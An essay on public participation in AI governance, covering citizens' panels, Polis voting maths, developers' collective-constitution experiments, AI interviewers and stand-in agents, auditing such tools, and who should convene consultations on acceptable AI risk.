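| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Four days | Two universities | AI's effects on society |

None of these panels had catastrophic risk or loss of control as its main question. The People's Panel came closest, because the summit it followed was about those risks, but its members didn't say how much of that risk they would accept. In Belgium, one member wrote a poem comparing AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom, but none of the panel's nine messages was about losing control of AI or about AI-made biological weapons. A government can learn from these panels what conditions people attach to chatbots, medical AI and automated decisions, but not what chance of a catastrophe they would tolerate.

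### How far discussion changed people's minds

The Belgian organisers gave the members the same questionnaire before and after the panel, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell most, from 2.9 to 1.5. This is odd, because the members warned in their own report of rising unemployment and lost pay. Perhaps they thought governments could prevent both, or perhaps a single question was too crude to capture the views they had formed.

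The organisers said these figures confirmed that citizens' panels transform their members. But they had no control group of similar people who answered both questionnaires without taking part in the panel. AI was in the news throughout those months, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

Stanford's 2023 forum had a control group of 1,108 people, and its results show how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations even without informing them. The table gives the participants' average support out of 10. The control group's change is calculated by subtraction, using Chang and colleagues' figures.

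| | Before | After | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| US | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Support fell among participants in all four countries. In Germany, it fell about half as much among people who hadn't discussed anything, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The difference was significant in the other three countries.

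Most opinions moved less than this. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 questions in each country and found significant differences on 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the US, or 30 of 144 comparisons. If discussion had no effect, about seven comparisons would still have passed the usual 5% test by chance, so a few of the 30 results are probably due to chance. The forum changed some minds, but discussion had no detectable effect on most questions.

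Even this comparison is imperfect, because only 39% of the people invited to the discussions attended, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. Those who gave up a weekend to attend may have been more open to persuasion than those who only had to complete a survey.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, by between four and nine points depending on the country. The published comparison with the control group covers only the policy proposals, so it can't show how much of this rise came from the discussions. A company that hopes people will use its chatbots has an interest in such a result. Rising trust is a poor measure of a panel's success, because members who hear good evidence of a serious danger should become more worried.

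### Is the subject too difficult?

One member of the Belgian panel abstained on the message about human control because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. The organisers had tried to prevent this by leaving out how AI works and focusing on how it affects people. They argued that citizens' expertise is social and human, not technological.

That division is sensible for questions about acceptable risk. People can judge how much delay they would accept for a safer model without knowing how a company trains one, just as jurors can weigh DNA evidence without knowing how to analyse a blood sample. But people do need to know what could go wrong, how likely it is and how sure the experts are.

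Loss of control is a harder topic for a panel. After weeks of debate, the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups still put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20% and 0.12%. Sixty people won't settle the matter after six days of learning, and nobody should ask them to. They could instead decide what a developer should have to prove if the chance is one in five, and what it should have to prove if the chance is one in 800. If they would demand the same proof in both cases, the government can act before the experts agree. If not, the government learns how much the required proof depends on the experts' dispute.

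### Can the organisers steer the result?

Panel members know mostly what the organisers and witnesses tell them. The Belgian panel began with demonstrations of 15 applications of AI, in fields such as health and job placement. These gave members something concrete to discuss, but accident reports would have done so too. The seven-member committee that oversaw the process included someone from Microsoft.

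The question put to a panel can steer it before the first witness speaks. The 2024 Stanford and Meta forum asked "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]*, which assumes that they should. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the industry-wide forum's guiding questions as how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. Neither question is about whether companies are releasing agents too soon.

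Kyi and colleagues are more confident, citing research in which assembly members saw through powerful groups' attempts to frame an issue. They think members would do the same with companies that want people's data. Panel members do have some advantages over newspaper readers, since they can question witnesses and discuss the answers together. But it is easier to spot a slanted argument than to notice that nobody has raised a subject.

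Organisers have several ways to reduce the problem. In Belgium, the members chose the subtopics, and the speakers responded to points the members had raised. For the industry-wide forum, academics and non-profits checked the briefing materials for balance. On a question as contentious as AI risk, a convenor could go further and run two panels at once, each hearing witnesses chosen by a different side. If both panels made the same recommendation, it would be hard to attribute it to the choice of witnesses.

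### Who says no?

People who decline an invitation may differ from those who accept in ways relevant to the subject. Before the 2023 forum, 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while a Pew survey that July found that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The questions were not identical, but a gap this large suggests that the forum attracted people who already liked the technology. Chang and colleagues adjusted the results for age, gender and education, but that would not correct for participants' existing interest in the technology, so their statement that the results apply to each country's whole population is too strong.

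To get reluctant people to come, the Belgian organisers sent half of the invitations to people in less favourable economic circumstances, paid each member €320, arranged childcare, and offered hotel rooms to those who lived far away. All 60 members came to the first weekend and only three dropped out later. Even so, the panel had more members who had been through higher education than planned (47%, against a target of 41%) and fewer who had left school by the end of lower secondary education (16%, against a target of 22%).

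Quotas on attitudes can fix some problems that quotas on education can't. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, used a poll to measure public concern about climate change and selected members in the same proportions. An assembly on AI could do the same for worry about AI and use of it. It would still miss people who distrust every official invitation, and that group may be large, since one in five respondents in Bryson Gillette's poll trusted nobody on AI safety.

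### Cost and speed

A good assembly costs a lot per participant. In Belgium, the members' fees came to €19,200, and the organisers also paid for facilitators, interpreters, hotels and food. Climate Assembly UK, with about 110 members, cost roughly £520,000. That is a lot for a charity, but less than 1% of AISI's annual spending.

Speed is the more serious difficulty. The Belgian panel took about 15 weeks from the first letters to the final vote, not counting planning. An assembly could not decide on a release as fast as AISI reported on Mythos, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time the assembly finished.

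An assembly can work faster if the organisers shorten the time members spend learning, as online deliberative polls do, but then members have less chance to understand an unfamiliar danger. An assembly is better used to set rules that will outlast any one model, such as which abilities should trigger a delay, with testers left to apply them. France's climate convention, which met over nine months, tackled long-term policy of this kind. Supporters of a standing UK or global assembly on AI hope to save time by having members ready before a question arises. A standing body would still need to replace its members regularly, or they would gradually become insiders and stop resembling the public.

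## Online and AI-assisted consultation of large numbers of people

A citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members and takes months. Online tools can consult thousands of people in a week or two, and AI can now interview them individually, summarise what they wrote or argue on their behalf. The main weakness of these methods is that participants, and sometimes the organisers, can't check how the software turned people's answers into a result.

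### Voting on each other's statements

Polis is open-source software that became known through vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project that used it to consult the public on regulating Uber. A Polis conversation has five steps:

1. The convenor writes some opening statements and sends out a link.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass".
3. They can add short statements of their own for others to vote on. The convenor can reject these.
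4. The software places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together, and divides the map into between two and five groups.
5. A report shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them.

Suppose 100 people vote on statements about AI, and the software finds one group of 80 and another of 20. To find common ground, it calculates each statement's "group-aware consensus" by multiplying the share of the first group that agrees with it by the share of the second.

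| Statement | Group A (80 people) | Group B (20 people) | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should publish their test results | 60 agree (75%) | 16 agree (80%) | 76% | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 |
| The government should be able to block a release | 76 agree (95%) | 4 agree (20%) | 80% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| Companies alone should decide when to release a model | 8 agree (10%) | 18 agree (90%) | 26% | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 |

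Blocking releases is the most popular idea overall, but publishing test results has by far the highest score because both groups support it. The score protects a minority from being outvoted, but only if the software identifies that minority as a group. If five people in group A had a serious objection to publication, the score would hardly change. A minister may also need an answer on blocking releases because people disagree about it.

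*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, which had a median of 332 participants. Convenors wrote a median of 23 opening statements per conversation. Participants disagreed in 29% of their votes on these statements, compared with 17% of their votes on each other's statements.

Participants also don't all see the same statements. The software picks the next one at random but favours statements that are new, divide the groups or attract agreement. After ten votes, it estimates agreement at 11/12 for a statement that everyone liked and 1/12 for one that everyone disliked. It then squares the weights, so the popular statement is 121 times as likely to come up next, other things being equal. As a result, a statement that early voters dislike can become unlikely to appear before many people have voted on it. A bug removed this weighting between March 2025 and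 July 2026, so the same consultation would have shown people different statements in 2024 and in early 2026.

The groups are less certain than they look in a report. The software builds each new grouping on the previous one, so the result depends partly on how the conversation unfolded. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch in 112 conversations, the number of groups changed in 42 of them, usually increasing. Neither number is necessarily right, but the number of groups affects the scores. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.51 if there are three. The software also always divides participants into at least two groups, so it tends to report a division even among people who largely agree.

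### The developers' first experiments

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used a modified version of Polis to ask 1,002 Americans how an AI chatbot should behave. They wanted to write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

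The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept only 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, and ideas they considered unworkable, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. They then selected statements in order of group-aware consensus, highest first, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which means roughly 85% support in each of the two groups the software had found.

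Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested and did about equally well at maths and language, so public input evidently needn't make a model worse. But the researchers had no direct test of whether the model followed its principles, and they hadn't asked participants what it should do when two principles conflict. Many questions about risk involve such a conflict, for example whether a chatbot should answer a biology student's question if the answer would also help a terrorist.

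OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI project, from the same year, gave $100,000 to each of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). In its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI*, the company had described such efforts as complementing government regulation, not replacing it. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Believes the Public Should Have A Say in Steering Powerful AI*, the teams found that opinions could change from one day to the next and that the results often favoured people who were optimistic about AI.

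Agreement was hard to reach, and some of it was on points so general that few people would be likely to object. Rappler, a news site that was part of the programme, reported that one team found 85% of its participants supported a clause saying that a policy should be "expanded on and updated regularly as new issues arise". Another team, led by Chatham House and vTaiwan, worried that stressing consensus would hide the variety of opinions. It instead used language models to sort related statements by theme and display them as a map, according to *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024).

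Neither project became a regular way of making decisions. OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team in January 2024 to build public input into its models. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. She adds that a small internal team wrote Anthropic's new constitution of January 2026 with input from the model and a few outside experts, but not from the public.

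### AI interviewers and mediators

Polis participants can only vote on statements or write new ones, whereas an AI interviewer can ask people what they mean. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude chatbot to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), the interviewer asked a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to each answer. Claude then sorted the interviews into categories, and a small team of researchers analysed them.

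Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer asked why, some said they wanted more time with their families. The most common worries were AI's unreliability (27%), its threat to jobs and the economy (22%) and people's loss of autonomy (22%). The answers could help a government decide which concerns to investigate, but they do not show how common those concerns are in the population, because everyone interviewed was a Claude user who had chosen to take part. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led people to dwell on the positive.

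A survey from the same months shows how much it matters who takes part. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI. Among those who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Views on regulation differed much less, with 74% of the heaviest users wanting the government involved, compared with 71% of all respondents. A consultation therefore needs to include non-users to find out which questions a sample of users would get badly wrong.

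An AI mediator drafts a common position for a group. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. Each participant writes an opinion, and the model drafts statements that the whole group might accept, then revises a draft after participants criticise it. In a large British study, participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators.

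A well-written statement can still mislead its recipients. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which describes an earlier system of this kind, warned that someone might present such a text as unanimous and use it to justify actions the group never supported. In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) prefer that AI find agreement among statements people have written rather than write the agreement itself. If a person wrote the statement, the others at least voted on something that one of them meant. Their paper also cites research showing that AI summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model reads the contributions.

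### AI agents that stand in for people

Interviews and mediation still take up people's time. In AI-delegated deliberation, people hand most of the work to an agent. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, tested this on a public website:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views.
2. When a discussion opens, the agent can use its notes to write an opinion for the user, who may not know that the discussion exists.
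3. The agents propose common statements and rank them all.
4. A voting rule compares the statements in pairs and picks a winner.
5. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them an action that may have misrepresented them.

The correction step had little effect, since only eight of 91 users ever changed an opinion that their agent had submitted. The others may have been satisfied, but some evidence suggests that the opinions came from the model rather than the users. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745 (1 means identical), than those written after the agent had interviewed its user on the topic, which averaged 0.649. The size of this difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance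 is".

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a common statement. Statements that represented the participants well tended to be vague, while those specific enough to act on tended to lose support, which may explain OpenAI's 85% clause. But two AI models did the judging, and asking the users would have been more informative. The models' ratings differed widely. One rated a deliberately specific statement as more representative of users than a plain AI summary in 26% of comparisons, and the other did so in 87%.

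*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, in which 746 Americans divided a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways. Each person joined a discussion themselves, sent an agent to represent them, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. On average, they rated joining the discussion 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent 6.9, and using the single AI 6.1.

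In the headline result, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, but agents closed only a little over half of the gap when participants compared the three processes directly at the end, and about 40% in ratings made during the processes. "Taking part directly" meant talking to four AI agents playing other people, so the trial doesn't show how stand-ins compare with a real discussion among humans. When participants were asked to imagine such a discussion, they split evenly between preferring it and preferring a stand-in.

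Before this trial, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which every person was simulated. An agent had more influence on the budget if it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. In a real consultation, people who could afford a better agent, or knew how to instruct it, would in effect have more than one vote. A convenor could reduce this problem by giving everyone the same model and word limit.

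The researchers suggest that agents could discuss confidential material that companies and governments can't show the public, such as details of a dangerous capability. But then people couldn't judge whether their agent had used the material as they would have.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore wants to combine the fast methods with the slow ones. Her plan has three tiers:

1. Language models consult people around the world and produce, within months, a short draft of what most of them want AI to do and never do. The results can show where regions differ.
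2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, and a global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

The result would be a global constitution for AI. No court would enforce it, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, as they do the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

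She and Audrey Tang have called for an assembly that is independent of developers and governments. She would start with the assemblies if there were a few years to spare, but she fears there isn't time, and argues that only the companies' platforms can reach enough people quickly. No government or broadcaster has two-way contact with as many people at once. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Meta has reported a billion for Meta AI, and Gemini has more than 900 million.

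The platforms are the fastest way to let hundreds of millions of people take part, but surveys can also find out quickly what people think. YouGov questioned its 51,993 Americans in under six weeks, and Pew already surveys 25 countries, so a sample that included non-users could be surveyed within the months that Landemore allows for the first tier. This would not give everyone a chance to speak, which is much of what she wants, but it would show how far the users' answers differ from everyone else's.

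Landemore concedes that the users would be unrepresentative, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations built on them and corrected this. But those corrections took generations of campaigning, and the people left out lived under the rules in the meantime. If AI develops as fast as she fears, the first draft may be the only one that has any influence.

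She also concedes that models have values of their own. The Economist compared 25 of them with surveys from 88 countries and found that some were more secular or more individualist than any country surveyed. To partly address the opacity of a single model, she proposes a team of different models whose disagreements would leave a record. This might do little about values that the models share. On HABERMOLT, agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar to each other (0.747) as the site's own agents did.

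Opaque summaries are the third problem. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of them about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might group these under "community impact", and neither the residents nor the organisers would easily notice. Landemore's second tier would help if the people discussing the draft shared the missing concern. They would be more likely to notice the omission if they could see the original comments.

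The main weakness of her plan is that AI developers have an interest in the outcome. She wants their chatbots to ask people, among other questions, who should govern AI. Only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43% for independent experts, and a company might not want its product to collect that answer from a billion people. It could skew the results without falsifying anything by choosing a milder question, asking about benefits first, or publishing the results under categories that suit it. Even a company with good intentions would be using a tool that can influence people. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with AI changed voters' preferences, and others in which people thought a chatbot was unbiased because it agreed with them.

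Landemore proposes that the United Nations convene the final assembly, so that the companies that start the process do not end up owning it. That safeguard applies only after the companies have collected the answers and their models have written the draft. It would be safer if the companies only delivered the invitations and someone else wrote the questions and held the data.

Nobody has yet consulted people across many countries and produced a text for them to approve, so she goes too far when she tells Anthropic's chief executive that his own researchers have proved the first tier can work. The 2023 exercise produced a text from 1,002 people, all recruited by a survey company in one country. The interviews reached 159 countries but didn't produce a text for anyone to approve.

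An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises the whole approach, including citizens' assemblies. It argues that democracy depends on lasting groups such as parties, unions and churches, which have interests to defend and bargain with each other repeatedly. In one of its examples, doctors, patients and donor families took ten years to agree on an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. That is too slow for a decision about next year's AI models, but those groups could still object if the result was ignored, whereas a billion people who each talked to a chatbot would have no organisation to complain through.

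### What an independent body could audit

Weinberg notes that no international standard exists for AI tools in public deliberation, and that public institutions often lack the staff to check what they buy. An independent research body could do much of the checking:

- It could compare the participants with census data and with a survey that includes non-users, as Anthropic's two studies make possible for the US.
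- It could repeat some interviews with the questions in a different order, or with another company's model, and see whether the answers change.
- It could regroup the votes with other software. For Polis, Gelauff found that the exported data rarely show when convenors rejected statements or what each participant saw, so the software would have to start recording this.
- It could have people read a random sample of the original answers and compare their categories with the AI's. It could also add test comments with a rare opinion to a copy of the data and see whether the opinion survives in the summary.
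- It could return the summary to participants before it reaches a decision-maker, and publish the share who say that it misrepresents them.
- Where agents stand in for people, it could ask a sample of users to write their own opinions first, then compare these with what their agents wrote.

Most of these checks require data that the company or convenor holds, including private conversations. The auditor would therefore depend on them for access, as evaluators who test unreleased models depend on developers. Before the consultation begins, the auditor would need to secure the right to see the data and to publish its findings. Open-source code helps but isn't enough. Polis's code is public, but Gelauff still couldn't reproduce the groups Polis had reported.

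## Who should convene a consultation, on which questions, and with what duty to respond

An audit can show that a consultation reported people's views accurately, but not that the organisers asked the right people or that anyone will act on the answers. The commissioning body settles much of this at the start, when it decides what to ask, who will run the process and what it promises to do with the result.

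### Matching questions to people

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), an EA Forum essay, separates four tasks that people often lump together as AI governance. The table applies them to the website shutdowns of October 2026, which came after AI found flaws in PHP.

| Task | In the PHP case | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values and risk tolerance | How much disruption should people accept to prevent the theft of their data? | The public, in advance |
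| Diagnosing an incident | Which flaws did the models find, and is anyone exploiting them? | Technical experts |
| Responding to an emergency | Which websites should go offline tonight? | Officials, within limits that the public helped to set |
| Reviewing the response | Did officials shut down too much, or wait too long? | The public |

Assemblies work slowly, which helps people think about what they value but means they cannot diagnose an attack in progress. In an emergency, officials must act at once, yet they should not have unlimited power. Xiyue proposes that an assembly agree in advance on what officials may do, and that citizens judge afterwards whether officials stayed within those limits.

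The division is sound, but the public and the experts need each other for more of these tasks than the table shows. The Cumbrian sheep farmers knew things about their soil and flocks that would have improved the official diagnosis, so an expert team should have a way to hear from outsiders. Citizens who review an emergency need experts to tell them what officials could have known at the time, or they will judge with hindsight.

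A city has let residents set limits on a frightening technology before. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one species into another. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared a plague, and leading scientists publicly disagreed about the danger. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research under safeguards much like those scientists had proposed. The city council made the safeguards law in 1977.

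Observer credits these clear rules with turning Cambridge into a centre of biotechnology. The rules may have helped, but so did having Harvard and MIT in the same city. The case is better evidence that people without scientific training can reach a sensible decision about a technical risk. However, the city had legal power over the laboratory, and scientists on both sides could explain their evidence openly, advantages that a panel on advanced AI would not have.

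### Secret and hazardous information

Not all secret evidence about AI is dangerous to share, but some is. Xiyue warns that giving an assembly the information it would need to diagnose an incident could itself create hazards. An assembly setting a risk tolerance seldom needs such details. Its members should know, for example, that a model gave working instructions for making a pathogen, how often it did so and how much skill a user would need, but they don't need the instructions themselves.

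Consultation members who see only a summary of the test results have to trust whoever wrote it. British courts have a partial remedy for a similar problem. When the government relies on secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can see it and challenge it on behalf of someone who can't. A convenor could likewise ask two or three cleared experts, with no ties to the government or the developer, to read the full results and tell the members whether the summary is fair.

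Secrecy limits experts too. A virologist at a university may know more about pathogens than anyone at AISI and still have no access to an unreleased model. Organisers of an expert elicitation should therefore record who saw the confidential results, since two estimates may differ only because one expert had access and the other did not.

Secrecy hampers reviews most, because the body under review often holds the evidence. Some secrets become safer to publish over time. The details of a software flaw, for example, do little harm once everyone has fixed it, so officials could commit to releasing them by a certain date. But a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous, and only cleared reviewers should ever read it.

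### Five possible convenors

The body that commissions a consultation often shouldn't run it. In this table, authority means standing to ask a question on the public's behalf, and power means the ability to put the answer into effect.

| Convenor | Authority | Expertise | Neutrality | Speed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | High, through elected ministers | Strong on policy, weaker on AI | Low if it also promotes AI | Weeks for an open call, months for an assembly | High, if Parliament agrees |
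| Safety institute | Borrowed from ministers | Strong on testing, weak on public participation | Doubtful when its own tests are at issue | Fast with evidence, untried with the public | Low |
| Independent body | Low without a commission | Strong on participation or on testing, rarely both | Potentially high, depending on funders | Months | None |
| Developer | Low | Strongest on its own models | Low | Days or weeks | High over its own products |
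| International body | High in principle, contested in practice | Can recruit worldwide | Mixed, since member states have interests | Slow | Low without national laws |

Citizens' assemblies need official standing, public funding and a commitment to act on the results, which Landemore argues only public authorities, such as ministries, can supply. A minister can also put an assembly's recommendation into a bill. However, Canada's lopsided questionnaire shows why a ministry should not have sole control over how the questions are worded.

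An institute such as AISI would be better suited to giving evidence to a consultation than to convening one. It knows how strong the evidence is and which parts are safe to publish. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a US national council of 100 people, serving two-year terms, who would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates. Members would first have three months of training, and CAISI would probably play a central part in compiling and vetting the materials. That role looked more reasonable before CAISI officials reportedly began answering to the White House. Even a fully trusted institute would have a conflict of interest in this role, because members may want to ask whether its tests are any good.

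Independent participation specialists know how to run a discussion and have no product to sell or minister to protect, but no one is obliged to respond to their findings. The People's Panel of 2023 could present its recommendations on AI, but no government had commissioned them. An independent convenor therefore needs a contract that gives it control over witnesses and materials, guarantees publication, and names the minister who must reply.

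Developers have several advantages as conveners. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) points out that they are closest to the facts, can decide faster than governments can regulate, and operate across borders that no single government controls, and that some governments are undemocratic. Developers can also consult on a large scale. In 2022 Meta and Stanford brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. If users say they want a chatbot to behave differently, its developer can change it without waiting for a law.

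Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, sees three weaknesses in the developers' experiments. As the group's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* explains, the companies choose the questions, the answers don't bind them, and the processes fall short of established standards, for example by leaving out people who know little about AI. She asks whether a consultation commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever be real oversight. Such a consultation can at least be useful for deciding how a product should behave, but the company's conflict of interest is too great when the question is how much danger it may impose on other people.

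Developers have shown little sign of wanting to ask the public how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined 12 companies' safety policies and found that none documented a process for setting its risk tolerance. Scores for seeking outside guidance or public input were almost all 0%. Google DeepMind got 10% for using published research and information from industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public. Some companies did define a disaster. xAI defined it as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands, or that costs hundreds of billions of dollars. But no company stated what probability of such an event it would accept, so outsiders can't tell whether a release was within its limits.

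An international convenor could consult people in countries that have no AI developer but would share in any catastrophe. Landemore would have the UN host a final global assembly, and the UN can at least gather governments. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. But those participants were officials and organised interests, and a global assembly would need residents chosen by lot.

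For a national decision about risk, the best arrangement is for a minister to commission the consultation, an independent specialist to run it, and the safety institute and the developers to give evidence. This keeps the power to act with someone who answers to voters and ensures that nobody with a stake in the outcome chooses the witnesses.

### Standing and global assemblies

Most assemblies meet once and disband. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for the UK government to set up a permanent, properly funded one on AI and society. The call came from a one-day event with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Because this was a meeting of stakeholders, it is little evidence of whether the population wants a standing assembly. In support, the university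 cites an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. An assembly would give a voice to the few people selected for it, but whether others felt better represented would depend on their hearing about it and seeing it change something.

Proposals for a global assembly are older. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, the AI revolution, made the case for randomly chosen citizens in June 2023. The following year Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation, which works on global citizens' assemblies, set out five templates:

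- Citizens review the reports and declarations of AI summits. This is cheap and gives them something definite to respond to, but governments have already set the agenda.
- An independent global assembly on AI picks its members from the whole world. It would be the most representative, and probably the slowest and most expensive.
- Many local dialogues take place around the world and feed into a common result. More people take part, but someone has to combine answers from groups that may have discussed different things.
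- A technology-enabled process collects views from large numbers of people online, with the problems of access and opaque summaries that such tools bring.
- Organisers of assemblies on other subjects add AI to their agenda. This saves money but leaves members less time to learn.

Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give such processes a place in international negotiations. It follows a citizens' track on climate that began at COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, had described a global assembly that would start with climate and could later turn to AI. The government of Switzerland, which will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, is paying attention to the campaign. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities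 be placed more central* (2026) reports a workshop held in partnership with part of the Swiss foreign ministry.

The campaign's most useful idea is the "docking point". Davies describes it in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* as a place in the official process where leaders commit to hear and consider what citizens have concluded. In September 2026 the campaign was designing a toolkit so that communities could run assemblies themselves. Without docking points, these assemblies would produce reports that no negotiator had to read. The UN's second Global Dialogue, in New York in 2027, is another place to create one. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights groups, is also preparing for the Dialogue.

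Landemore and Tang want a global assembly for a different reason. Washington and Beijing each fear that slowing AI development would give the other the lead, and developers fear the same of their rivals. Landemore and Tang compare this to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They would all rather have the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only after he stops trusting the others to stay.

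As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 2 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above 50%. Good evidence that the rival will probably slow down is therefore enough to persuade it, without anyone forcing it to.

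Suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, because it brings a decisive lead. Racing then yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 4*p* however trustworthy the rival is. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and better evidence doesn't solve it. Landemore and Tang think the real situation is a stag hunt, since a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. A government that considers the danger remote would disagree. Trump has made winning the race against China a top priority, according to the Associated Press, so his government may well think the prisoner's dilemma is closer to the truth.

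Landemore and Tang argue that if the situation is a stag hunt, the players need verification and a witness they all believe, which would be the global assembly. Its members cannot inspect a data centre, though, so they would have to rely on evaluators for the facts. The assembly would add most if it set the thresholds and had a say in who did the checking.

### What binds the commissioning body

France's climate convention is the best-known example of a promise that went wrong. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how to cut the country's emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Xiyue rightly cites it as evidence that an assembly can turn a long-term target into concrete policies while weighing social justice. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

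The convention made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three at once, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and accepted the other 146. The government then weakened many of those. Members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, for example, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. A constitutional amendment on the environment failed because the two houses of parliament could not agree on its wording. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted about 10% of the proposals as adopted in full. The government claimed a far higher share because it included proposals adopted in part. At their last meeting, members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

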